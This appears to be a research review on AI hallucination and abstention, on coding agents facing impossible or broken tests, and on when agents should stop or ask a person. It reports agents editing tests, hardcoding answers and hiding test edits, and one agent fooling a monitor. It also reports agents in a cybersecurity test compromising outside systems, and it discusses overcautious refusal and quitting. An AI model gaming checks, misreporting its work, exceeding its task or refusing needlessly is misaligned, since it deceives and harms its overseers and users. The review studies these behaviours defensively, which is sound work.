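Even with an option to abstain and an explicit rule for using it, the model answered about four fifths of the questions and got 43% of those answers wrong, so it scored worse than if it had answered none. The selector let through about as many false answers as the simple check but roughly 70% more correct ones. The reinforcement learning results were inconclusive because none of the design changes that Terven and colleagues tried gave a consistent gain across three training runs.

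The error rates are probably somewhat too high, because the automatic grader accepted only listed answers. A partial human review found correct answers that the grader had marked wrong, but the selector still led after the corrections.

The selector did worse on a second set of questions, NQ-Open. It answered 9.5% of them and got 43% of those wrong, so its average score was slightly below the 0 that a system earns by always abstaining. With the human corrections, the shortfall was too small to distinguish from 0. Terven and colleagues had calibrated the selector on TriviaQA and did not adjust it for NQ-Open. An operator who wants this kind of protection should therefore calibrate the selector on the questions that users ask.

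### How often do current models guess?

The most widely reported figures come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, defines the *hallucination rate* as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

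This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its rate is 10/40, or 25%, although only 10% of its replies are false.

Late in 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest of any model Artificial Analysis listed. It was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Yet only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra. Knowing many facts and recognising the limits of that knowledge are separate abilities.

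A model that knows more can give more false answers overall. Suppose a model answers a share a of questions correctly, and its hallucination rate g is the share of the remaining questions that it answers falsely. Its false answers then make up g(1 − a) of all questions. This share falls as a rises, but it can still increase if g rises enough.

Two leading models show the effect. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right and had a net score of 46, so it got 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies it got about 59% right and about 5% wrong. Out of every 100 questions, Claude got about 9 more right than Gemini and about 17 more wrong. Claude would be the better choice only if a false answer did less than about half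 as much harm as a correct answer did good.

Models have improved on this test. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that the model had the best net score, 13, mainly because of its accuracy. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate had dropped from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy, so a model can give fewer false answers without giving fewer correct ones. In October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so the later rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra isn't comparable with the earlier figures and doesn't show that models got worse.

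Hallucination rates from different sources are not directly comparable. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, within hours, 2%. Artificial Analysis reported 51% for the same model on a different test. The choice of denominator alone can change the rate substantially. On *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B hallucinated in 30% of all its replies. The same hallucinations make up 44% of the questions it attempted and 49% of all the questions on which it failed to give a sound reply.

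### The cost of declining too often

A model can have a low hallucination rate without being useful. According to Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the older version of AA-Omniscience in September 2026, at 1%. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0, and that score would have been higher than those of all but a few of the models tested at the benchmark's launch.

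Robertson and colleagues asked 25 models for a short overview and three specific facts about people, places and things drawn at random from a large database. Declining to answer helped some models. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each recognised the subject in 38.8% of cases, but Llama declined 31.2% of the questions and Gemma 2.5%. As a result, Gemma described the subject wrongly in 58.7% of its replies, nearly twice Llama's 30%.

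Other models lost many correct answers by abstaining. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini declined 49.7% of the questions, while the larger GPT-5 declined 10.1%. The published rates imply that GPT-5-mini recognised the subject in only about 46% of all cases and misdescribed it in about 4%, compared with about 83% and 7% for GPT-5. The smaller model presumably knew less, so not all of its abstentions were mistakes. Still, a user who needs answers would accept GPT-5's few extra errors in exchange for many more correct answers.

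A system that abstains too often in effect treats c, the harm of a missing answer, as close to zero, when it is often higher. Someone who gets no answer about a drug interaction may take both drugs anyway or ask a less reliable source. An attacker may also be able to make the system abstain by giving it a false warning.

Jung and Gonen also asked about common, real concepts to check whether models abstained on questions they should answer. Most of the models abstained far more often on invented concepts, so their caution was selective. But Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, which abstained most on invented concepts, also tended to abstain more on real ones. Part of their good result may be due to a general reluctance to answer.

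Even a reply that abstains can mislead. Jung and Gonen read 64 such replies and found that 23 made specific claims about related concepts. In 11 of the 64, or 17.2%, at least one of those claims was false or described something that doesn't exist. PhantomBench counts all of these replies as successes, so its hallucination rates understate how often the models say something untrue. This also matters for a remedy that Robertson and colleagues propose for over-abstention, in which a model that declines to answer tells users where to find reliable information. That would make abstaining less of a problem for the user, but only if the suggested sources are real.

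## What happens when an agent can stop or report a broken task?

An agent that can't finish a task often has no equivalent of answering a question with "I don't know". If it is told to keep working until the tests pass, and they can't be passed honestly, it can only keep failing or cheat. In experiments, giving agents a way to stop or report the problem has usually reduced cheating, for some models by a large amount. Other models rarely use such an option, or use it only when firmly instructed to.

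An agent may notice that a task is broken and still cheat. Zhong and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to repair a function that copies objects in a machine-learning library. It fixed the bug and confirmed that the fix worked. One test still failed because the researchers had altered it to require something false. The model worked out that the test made no sense and wrote a short script to check. Its instructions were to leave the tests alone and to stop if it found a flawed one, but it reversed the condition in the test, submitted the result and mentioned the change in its summary.

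Training can produce this habit. In reinforcement learning, a coding agent typically earns a reward when its work passes automatic checks, so a cheat that passes earns the reward too. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. Its cheating rate on a set of impossible programming puzzles rose from 3% to 38%. They had first trained other versions to follow a written set of rules, including never to game an evaluation, but those versions learned to cheat too. The researchers chose tasks that allowed cheating on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how much cheating ordinary training causes.

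### How to make a task impossible

The puzzles came from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark that Zhong and colleagues published in October 2025. It has 349 tasks that involve repairing real software projects and 103 hard programming puzzles, all from existing collections. Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests in two ways. For the "one-off" version, it changed one expected result, so a test requiring f(2) to equal 4 might now require 5. For the "conflicting" version, it kept the original test and added a contradictory one, so f(2) had to equal both 4 and 5.

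For the software tasks, the researchers threw out any alteration that either the known correct repair or an unrepaired program could pass. They could not check the puzzles this way because they had no standard solutions for them.

The agents had instructions to follow the written specification wherever it disagreed with the tests, so the pass rate directly measures cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off software tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles.

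Agents cheated by editing the tests, writing code that recognised a particular test, redefining what counts as "equal", or counting calls so that the same input gave a different output the second time. On the conflicting software tasks, GPT-5 and o3 used all of these methods, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats.

Agents cheated more often on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on the impossible versions of hard ones, so they did not cheat because the programming was too hard for them.

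### An option to flag the task for a human

Agents on ImpossibleBench could normally submit up to ten times, and they got feedback on the failed tests after each submission. So an agent that submitted an honest program and pointed out the contradiction would normally be told that a test had failed and given another turn.

Zhong and colleagues then let agents that found an error in the task submit a fixed phrase asking for human intervention, which ended the run immediately. On the conflicting software tasks, this reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated on 50% of them, was much smaller. Performance on the original, solvable tasks dropped only a little.

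The agents' instructions had already told them to stop if they found a flawed test, but GPT-5 still cheated on 54% of tasks without the new option. The option added a specific action that counted as stopping, and it also ended the stream of failure notices. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

Ending runs early probably isn't the only way that the option to stop reduces cheating. Averaged over all the models, allowing several submissions instead of one raised cheating only from 33% to 38%. If an agent had an independent 33% chance of cheating on each of ten submissions, it would cheat in 98% of runs. So most agents that cheat apparently do so by their first submission, and the option to stop must change what they do before then. However, agents with tools can run the tests themselves, so they may fail many times before a single submission.

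### Locks, hidden tests and stricter instructions

The same study also tested restrictions, so their effects can be compared with those of letting the agent stop or report a broken task. Hiding the tests nearly ended cheating but hurt honest performance. The few programs that still passed mostly seemed to be honest attempts to allow for unexpected cases. Making the tests read-only didn't hurt honest performance, but it prevented only cheating that involved editing the tests.

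Read-only tests and the option to stop or report a broken task helped with different models. Making the tests read-only was especially effective for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing them and seldom used the option to stop or report. GPT-5 and o3 could get around read-only tests in several other ways, but they usually used that option when they had it. An operator who doesn't know which kind of model is running has a good reason to use both safeguards.

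Instructions alone also made a large difference on the puzzles. Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts, all of which told the agent not to modify the tests. The loosest told it to implement the specification and pass all the tests. The strictest told it to look for flawed tests, stop if it found one and explain the flaw. From the loosest prompt to the strictest, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting puzzles fell from as much as 92% to 1%, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. Removing only the demand to pass all the tests left both models' rates above 85%. The wording made no statistically significant difference on the solvable puzzles.

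On the software tasks, strict wording reduced cheating much less, from 66% to 54% for GPT-5 and from 55% to 50% for Claude Opus 4.1. Adding the exit then lowered GPT-5's rate by another 45 percentage points, a much larger drop than the wording produced.

A second model can also read the record of each run and look for cheating. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on the puzzles, but on the software tasks Sonnet caught 42% to 50% and Opus 57% to 65%. In one case, Opus 4.1 made a program behave incorrectly to satisfy an altered test and described this as keeping "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted that explanation. An agent's own report is therefore most useful on complicated tasks, where someone else is least likely to spot the problem.

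### A reporting tool, a written policy and both

Unlike Zhong and colleagues, who broke their tests deliberately, Gomez used nine programming problems whose tests were already defective, mostly because they accepted only one of several valid answers. Each of the eight models attempted each problem five times under each condition, for a total of 360 runs per condition. The policy was a file in the agent's workspace that defined reward hacking and listed prohibited methods, such as changing tests and hardcoding answers (writing the expected output directly into the program).

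Gomez counted any edit to a test file as hacking, even if the agent also submitted a correct program. Of the 95 runs with such edits under the four main conditions, 70 included a correct program. The table shows the published rates alongside the rates without those 70 runs.

| Condition | Hacked | Hacked, leaving out test edits with a correct program | Filed a report | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
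| Neither | 23.6% | 15.3% | – | 50.6% |
| Short instruction only | 16.9% | 7.8% | – | 50.3% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 10.6% | 16.4% | 53.6% |
| Written policy | 9.7% | 4.7% | – | 53.1% |
| Tool and policy | 5.3% | 3.6% | 26.4% | 52.5% |

The tool and policy together gave the lowest rate of hacked runs on either count, and the share of problems solved hardly changed. But the evidence for the tool itself is weaker on the narrower count, which leaves out the correct programs. Adding the tool to the policy cut hacked runs from 35 to 19 on Gomez's count but only from 17 to 13 on the narrower one, and a difference of four runs could easily be chance. The short instruction also did slightly better than the tool on the narrower count.

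Both ways of counting are defensible. An agent that writes a correct program and repairs a test that wrongly rejects it has arguably helped the user, and the baseline prompt did not forbid the repair. But only 2 of the 70 agents that did this mentioned the edit in their submission. Without that disclosure, a user who later relies on the tests would not know that an agent had changed them.

How hacks are counted also matters for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model that did worse with either measure alone. It hacked in 24.4% of its runs at baseline, 28.9% with the tool, 31.1% with the policy and 17.8% with both. With the short instruction not to hack, its rate doubled to 48.9%. The number of runs with hardcoded answers stayed at six, and the whole increase came from runs in which it edited the tests, which rose from 5 to 16. All 16 included a correct program. The instruction defined reward hacking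 as passing without "a correct, general solution", so those runs complied with its literal wording.

Flash's results also show that the hacking rate can fall without the model using the tool. With both the tool and the policy, Flash filed no reports, yet it hacked six fewer runs than with the policy alone. Those six are among the 16 hacked runs that the tool apparently prevented. Either the new wording affected the model or the difference was chance.

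Six of the eight models stopped hacking entirely with both measures in place. All 19 remaining cases came from Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 15 involved editing the test files. Locking those files would have blocked the edits, though the agents might have turned to hardcoding instead.

### How far the results generalise

Nine problems are too few to say much about broken tasks in general. One of them accounts for 31 of the 85 hacked runs at baseline, and the hacking rate ranged from 2.5% on one problem to 77.5% on another. Runs on the same problem resemble one another, so Gomez estimates that 360 runs carry about as much information as 27 independent ones for comparisons across problems. The most cautious published analysis still finds a clear effect from the tool and policy together, with the odds of hacking 5.6 times higher without them (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 14.6).

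The results also depend on which models were tested. Gomez screened 14 models and kept the eight that hacked in at least 8% of runs. The other six, including Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacked in 0% to 6.7% of runs, so they had little room to improve. The screening and baseline rates are identical, so Gomez apparently used the same runs for both. That would make the baseline slightly too high, because models that hacked more than usual by chance were more likely to be selected. It does not affect the comparison between the policy alone and the policy with the tool.

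### The option or the advice?

Some of the effect of Gomez's tool may come from the accompanying advice to prefer reporting. Gomez did not test the tool with a neutral description, so we can't tell how much. The instructions also changed when Gomez combined the tool with the policy. With the policy alone, agents were instructed not to complete the task if they faced a conflict, but with both, they were instructed to report the conflict and told that reporting did not count as failure.

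Another experiment comes closer to separating the effect of being able to quit from the effect of being told when to quit. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models in 144 scenarios, using a language model to simulate tools such as bank accounts and smart locks. The user's request was harmless but left out something important, and the simulator was designed to make mistakes likely. One group of agents received ordinary instructions. A second group was told it could quit at any time, and a third was told to quit if it couldn't rule out bad consequences or needed more information to act safely.

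On a safety scale from 0 to 3, merely mentioning the option raised the average score by 0.17, and the instructions on when to quit raised it by 0.40. Average helpfulness, on the same scale, fell by less than 0.01 and by 0.03. Models varied widely:

| Model | Safety: ordinary instructions | Safety: may quit | Safety: must quit if unsure | Quit rate: may quit | Quit rate: must quit if unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
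| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 1.46 | 2.22 | 34% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 1.75 | 2.11 | 1% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 1% | 0% |

Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents have a "compulsion to act" that the option to quit does not overcome on its own. GPT-5 fits this conclusion, since it almost never quit until its instructions said when to. But quitting can't account for all of its improvement. GPT-5 gained 0.33 points on average while quitting 12% of the time, so each quit would have had to add about 2.8 points on a 3-point scale. More likely, the instructions also made it more careful in the scenarios where it didn't quit. No agents were given the cautious instructions without the option to quit, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain depended on having the option.

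The agents with ordinary instructions could also quit, by giving a final answer that said they could not go on safely. Gomez's agents could always have mentioned a defect in their submission, but they often noticed something wrong and didn't report it. A monitor found complaints about the tests in the reasoning or code comments of 797 of 1,800 runs, but agents raised such a complaint in only 213 submissions. In these experiments, the operator is partly giving the agent a new action and partly making clear that an action it already had is acceptable.

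Newer models may need less persuading to leave the tests alone. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash seven of the conflicting software tasks, with options to stop, ask or report to a human. When the prompt included no further temptation, none of the models edited a protected test in 46 runs. Every agent had these options, so the result doesn't show that the options were the reason. Zhang also told the agents at the start that the tests contradicted each other, and counted only edits to the test files, which leaves out cheating inside the program.

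The wording of Zhang's prompts affected whether agents reported the problem. With a prompt that set out the agent's scope, Claude Fable 5.1 reported to a human in all 13 runs. With ImpossibleBench's wording, which tells the agent to stop if it finds a flawed test, it stopped without reporting in all 7 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol reported in only 2 of 16 runs across both wordings. An agent that stops without reporting avoids cheating, but it leaves the broken test in place for the next agent.

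### What a report tells the operator

A good report lets someone repair the task. One of Gomez's problems asked for any pair of numbers with a certain mathematical property, but the test accepted only one set of answers. One of those answers contained the date of the programming contest, which no correct method could have produced. Claude Fable 5 reported this, explained how it had verified its own answers, and described a test that would accept any valid pair. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported most often. When it had both measures, it reported in 24 runs and also submitted a correct program in 10 of them. An agent can therefore report a defect and still do the work, unless reporting ends the run, as it did on ImpossibleBench.

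Gomez compared these reports with automatic monitoring of the agents' visible reasoning and code comments. In the 720 runs with the reporting tool, monitoring alone identified the actual defect in 38.2%, and adding the reports raised this to 48.3%. The reports were also more reliable, with 153 of 154 (99.4%) naming the real defect, compared with 85.8% of the monitor's alerts. In this experiment, no agent had anything to gain from a false report.

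An agent can report only what it can notice. In one problem, the faulty answer was in a set of tests that the agents never saw, and the agents and the monitor very rarely, if ever, flagged it.

Most reports did not replace a hack. The tool alone led to 59 reports but only 31 fewer hacked runs. With the policy already in place, adding the tool led to 95 reports and 16 fewer hacked runs. Many agents that filed a report would presumably have submitted an honest program otherwise. Their reports are still useful for fixing tests, but they didn't prevent cheating.

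### The cost on tasks that aren't broken

All these cheating rates apply to tasks that are already broken. In ordinary use most tasks are presumably sound, and an agent that can stop may give up on some that it could have finished. Suppose a share b of tasks is broken and the exit lowers cheating on those by d. Suppose also that it makes the agent abandon a share l of the sound tasks it would otherwise have completed. If a cheat does harm H and a completed task is worth V, the exit is worth having when

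b × d × H > (1 − b) × l × V

For GPT-5 on the conflicting software tasks, d was 0.45. If 2% of tasks are broken and the agent abandons 1% of the sound ones, the left side is 0.009H and the right side is 0.0098V. The exit is then worth having if a cheat does slightly more harm than a completed task does good. If the agent abandons 5% of the sound tasks, a cheat has to do more than five times as much harm as a completed task does good.

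There is little evidence on how often agents stop or report tasks that have nothing wrong with them. Zhong and colleagues found only a small loss on solvable tasks. Gomez tested sound problems only without the reporting tool, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents would have reported them by mistake. Bonagiri and colleagues used only risky scenarios. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of these with almost no loss of helpfulness, but its helpfulness score was only about 1 out of 3 to begin with, so it had little room to fall. An agent that quit routine work at the same rate would be useless. In some of the risky scenarios, the agent lacked only a detail and could have asked the user for it instead of quitting.

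Whether repeated feedback is worthwhile also depends on the share of broken tasks. On average, extra submissions raised the share of solvable software tasks that agents completed from 80% to 83%, and raised cheating on impossible ones by five percentage points. If 2% of tasks are broken, extra submissions would lead to about 29 more completed tasks and one more case of cheating per 1,000 tasks. Most operators would accept that, especially if the agent can also flag broken tasks.

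### Training agents to stop

The lack of an exit can also contribute to real harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents acted far outside their assigned tasks during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's review, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

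This fits the experiments, but it doesn't isolate the effect of an exit, because nobody reran the tests with one added and everything else unchanged. OpenAI also blames reward hacking, unauthorised communication and agents adopting one another's goals. Its remedies include stronger isolation and monitoring as well as changes to training.

One of those changes is to the graders that score agents during training, which now also reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. An exit that an operator adds at deployment helps only if the agent prefers it to cheating, as GPT-5 usually did and Claude Opus 4.1 often did not. Rewarding safe stopping during training could make agents more likely to prefer the exit. OpenAI gives no figures on how well this works.

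Rewarding an agent for stopping can go wrong in the same way as rewarding a model for saying "I don't know", which led one small model to decline every question. If an agent earns credit for stopping on any difficult task, it may learn to stop on ones it could have solved. Avoiding this requires knowing which tasks are broken. Deliberately altered tasks like those in ImpossibleBench help because the developer knows which ones no program can pass without cheating.

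## Does being able to ask a person make an agent safer?

Asking a person makes an agent safer when the person can tell a good action from a bad one and the agent waits for the answer. An agent that asks may get the detail it lacks and finish the work, unlike one that stops or reports a broken task. But the agent first has to notice it needs help, and in tests many agents that could ask a question guessed instead.

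### What is an answer worth?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the choice between acting and asking. An agent's goal is to do whatever is best for a person, and it is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to her. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

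Acting at once is worth E[U], the average value of the action. A person who knows U allows the action only when U is above 0, so waiting is worth

E[max(U, 0)]

This is never less than E[U] or 0, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0.

Suppose an agent proposes to clean up a customer database. The clean-up has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to the company and a 20% chance of deleting records the company needs, which is worth −30. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. Asking someone who knows which records matter is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because she blocks the clean-up if it would delete needed records.

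If she makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, she approves 90% of the good clean-ups and 10% of the bad ones. Asking is then worth 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 6 = 6.6. If she approves 93% of requests regardless of merit, as people who get too many requests may end up doing, asking is worth only 0.93 × 2 = 1.86.

| What the agent does | Average value | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | 2 | 6 |
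| Asks someone who is always right | 8 | 0 |
| Asks someone who is wrong 10% of the time | 6.6 | 0.6 |
| Asks someone who approves 93% of everything | 1.86 | 5.58 |

The person who approves nearly everything lowers expected harm a little, but only because she blocks 7% of clean-ups, including good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if a person's decision doesn't depend on U, either acting without asking or switching off is always at least as good as asking.

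Asking a person can help a lot even if she sometimes makes mistakes. If she is wrong with probability e, asking is worth 8 − 14e, which is better than acting without asking as long as e is below about 43%. She may also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by letting her approve an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means noisier decisions. With β = 10, she would approve 73% of the good clean-ups but only 5% of the bad ones, and asking would be worth about 5.6.

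The benefit of asking depends on the agent being unsure of U. If it knew that U was 10, acting would be worth 10, while asking someone who is wrong 10% of the time would be worth 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent that is certain of U should defer only to a person who never errs. In their example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. An agent that is certain but wrong is dangerous because it won't ask. Making the agent less certain than the evidence warrants isn't a good solution, because it will then defer when it could have done something useful.

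### What the off-switch game assumes

In the game, the agent and the person want exactly the same thing, asking carries no penalty, and there is only one action to decide on. Later papers relaxed these assumptions. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) reports that Carey dropped the exact match in aims, while Freedman and Gleave studied repeated decisions and showed that the main results hold only if asking carries no penalty. In the database example, asking the person who errs 10% of the time is worthwhile only if the request itself lowers the payoff by less than 6.6 − 2 = 4.6. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allowed any pattern of beliefs and human error, and found that the agent's best choice depends on only five statistics.

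Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the person is the agent's only source of information about U. If the agent could learn U some other way, it might have a reason to disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

Garber and colleagues criticise the assumption that the person knows everything the agent knows. In their example, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The agent doesn't know this, but it knows whether the code for deleting the files is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

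| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person has to decide without knowing whether the code is legacy or modern. Her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The agent does better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code, which is worth 1.75. So even an agent that shares the person's aims can have a good reason not to ask.

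In this game the agent can't tell the person which code it has. If it could, she would approve only the two good combinations, and asking would be worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2. The expected harm would be 0, compared with 0.25 under either of the other policies. An approval request is therefore more useful if it includes what the agent has found out.

In this model, more information and communication never lower the best average outcome, but they don't always make the agent ask more often. Garber and colleagues give cases in which the agent asks less when the person knows more or the agent knows less. So an operator can't judge an agent's safety just by counting how often it asks.

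### Learning from a mentor when mistakes are permanent

An agent that works for months faces thousands of decisions, and it isn't much use if it asks a person about all of them. But most learning algorithms rely on trial and error, which is a bad way to learn when mistakes can be irreparable, as in surgery. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies whether an agent can avoid such mistakes while asking a mentor less and less often.

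In their model, the agent sees a new input at each of T steps and either chooses an action or asks the mentor, who shows what she would do. Let μₜ be the chance of avoiding a catastrophe at step t if none has happened before. The chance of avoiding one altogether is then

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Small risks compound quickly over many steps. With a 0.1% risk at each step, the chance of getting through 10,000 steps is about 0.005%.

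*Regret* is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues wanted both regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach 0 as the number of steps, T, grows. They first proved that this is impossible in general. If the share of steps on which an agent asks approaches 0, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In the worst case, then, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would.

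The proof divides the possible inputs into many small regions, and knowing the right action in one region doesn't help the agent find the right action in another. If there are far more regions than questions the agent can ask, it has to guess in most regions. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, but over enough steps the chance of avoiding catastrophe goes to 0.

The agent can succeed if two further conditions hold. The first is *local generalisation*, which means that the mentor's action for one input is almost as safe for a similar input. Copying it adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the inputs, for some fixed number L. The second is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were recoverable. Plaut and colleagues state this using the Littlestone and VC dimensions, two standard measures of how many patterns of actions a class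 of policies can produce. If they use the VC dimension, the inputs must also not be too concentrated in a small region.

The algorithm keeps a list of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that have agreed with the mentor. It asks the mentor at random times and uses the answers to update the weights. It also asks whenever it is about to take an action that it has not seen the mentor choose on a similar enough input. Updating the weights limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and asking about unfamiliar inputs limits the risk from each mistake.

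The agent may need a very long time to become self-sufficient. If n numbers describe each input, the bound on the number of questions over T steps grows roughly as T raised to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2). Ignoring the bound's other factors, that is 100,000 questions in a million steps when n is 1, and about 720,000 when n is 10. The guarantee also only compares the agent with its mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor can be as dangerous as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI for an application that has no almost perfectly safe mentor.

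*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) studies agents that must earn rewards as well as avoid catastrophe, in settings where one action can permanently change what is possible later. For example, one of two actions might lead to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. An agent on its own can't find out which is which without risking the bad one, but it can ask the mentor. The paper proves that, under similar conditions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while the share of steps on which it asks approaches 0. Earlier results of this kind assumed a finite number of situations, so an agent could eventually ask about every one.

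### Do agents notice when they need to ask?

The mentor algorithm measures how unfamiliar an input is and asks for help when it is too unfamiliar. An agent built on a language model usually has to recognise for itself that it lacks something it needs. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents can do this on 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing SQL database queries.

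Each task is one that strong models could already solve, with three to five "blockers" added. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing information, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. One task asks the agent to count "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Another asks about schools in northern California but names schools in the south. The agent can't resolve a blocker by looking up the answer or guessing, but it has a tool for asking a simulated person. A language model plays this person. It answers only questions about the blockers and replies that any others are irrelevant.

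Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that their reference models solved at most 5% of the time without the asking tool. They measured the quality of an agent's questions in two ways. *Recall* is the share of blockers that the agent asks about, and *precision* is the share of its questions that concern a blocker. The *Ask-F1* score combines them:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

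An agent can't get a good Ask-F1 score by asking about everything. If it asks 50 questions and finds four of five blockers, its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

The table shows how often each model solved a task in at least one of three attempts, first with all the missing information and then with the asking tool instead.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved with asking tool | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
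|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SQL** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software engineering** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
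| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The tool helped Claude and Gemini with SQL, but every model still did far worse than it did with full information. One reason is that an agent has to resolve every blocker to solve a task. If Claude had an independent 61% chance of finding each of four blockers, it would find all four in about 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would find all four at least once about 36% of the time, which is close to its actual success rate of 39.3%. The same calculation greatly underestimates the GPT models' success rate on SQL, so their useful questions are probably concentrated in a few easier tasks.

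HiL-Bench measures whether agents silently do wrong work, not whether that work causes harm. Miscounting pit stops is harmless, but the same habit could be dangerous in an agent that handles prescriptions or payments. In one run, GPT-5.4 had information that a column did not exist in the live database but used that column in its query anyway. Someone who saw only the finished query would have no warning that the agent had made up part of it.

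Asking also depends on other abilities. Trinh and colleagues ran the SQL tasks again with Claude Opus 4.6, giving it the task description and the asking tool but no tools for inspecting the database, looking up business rules or running queries. Its recall fell from 61% to 11%. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which often appear in the description itself. The test covered only one model in one domain, but the effect was large. An operator who removed the inspection tools for safety would make the agent much worse at noticing what it doesn't know.

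The models failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely asked questions. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged one per SQL task, although each task had about four blockers. Gemini averaged 6.6 questions, but many were too broad to get an answer. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer without asking about the problem.

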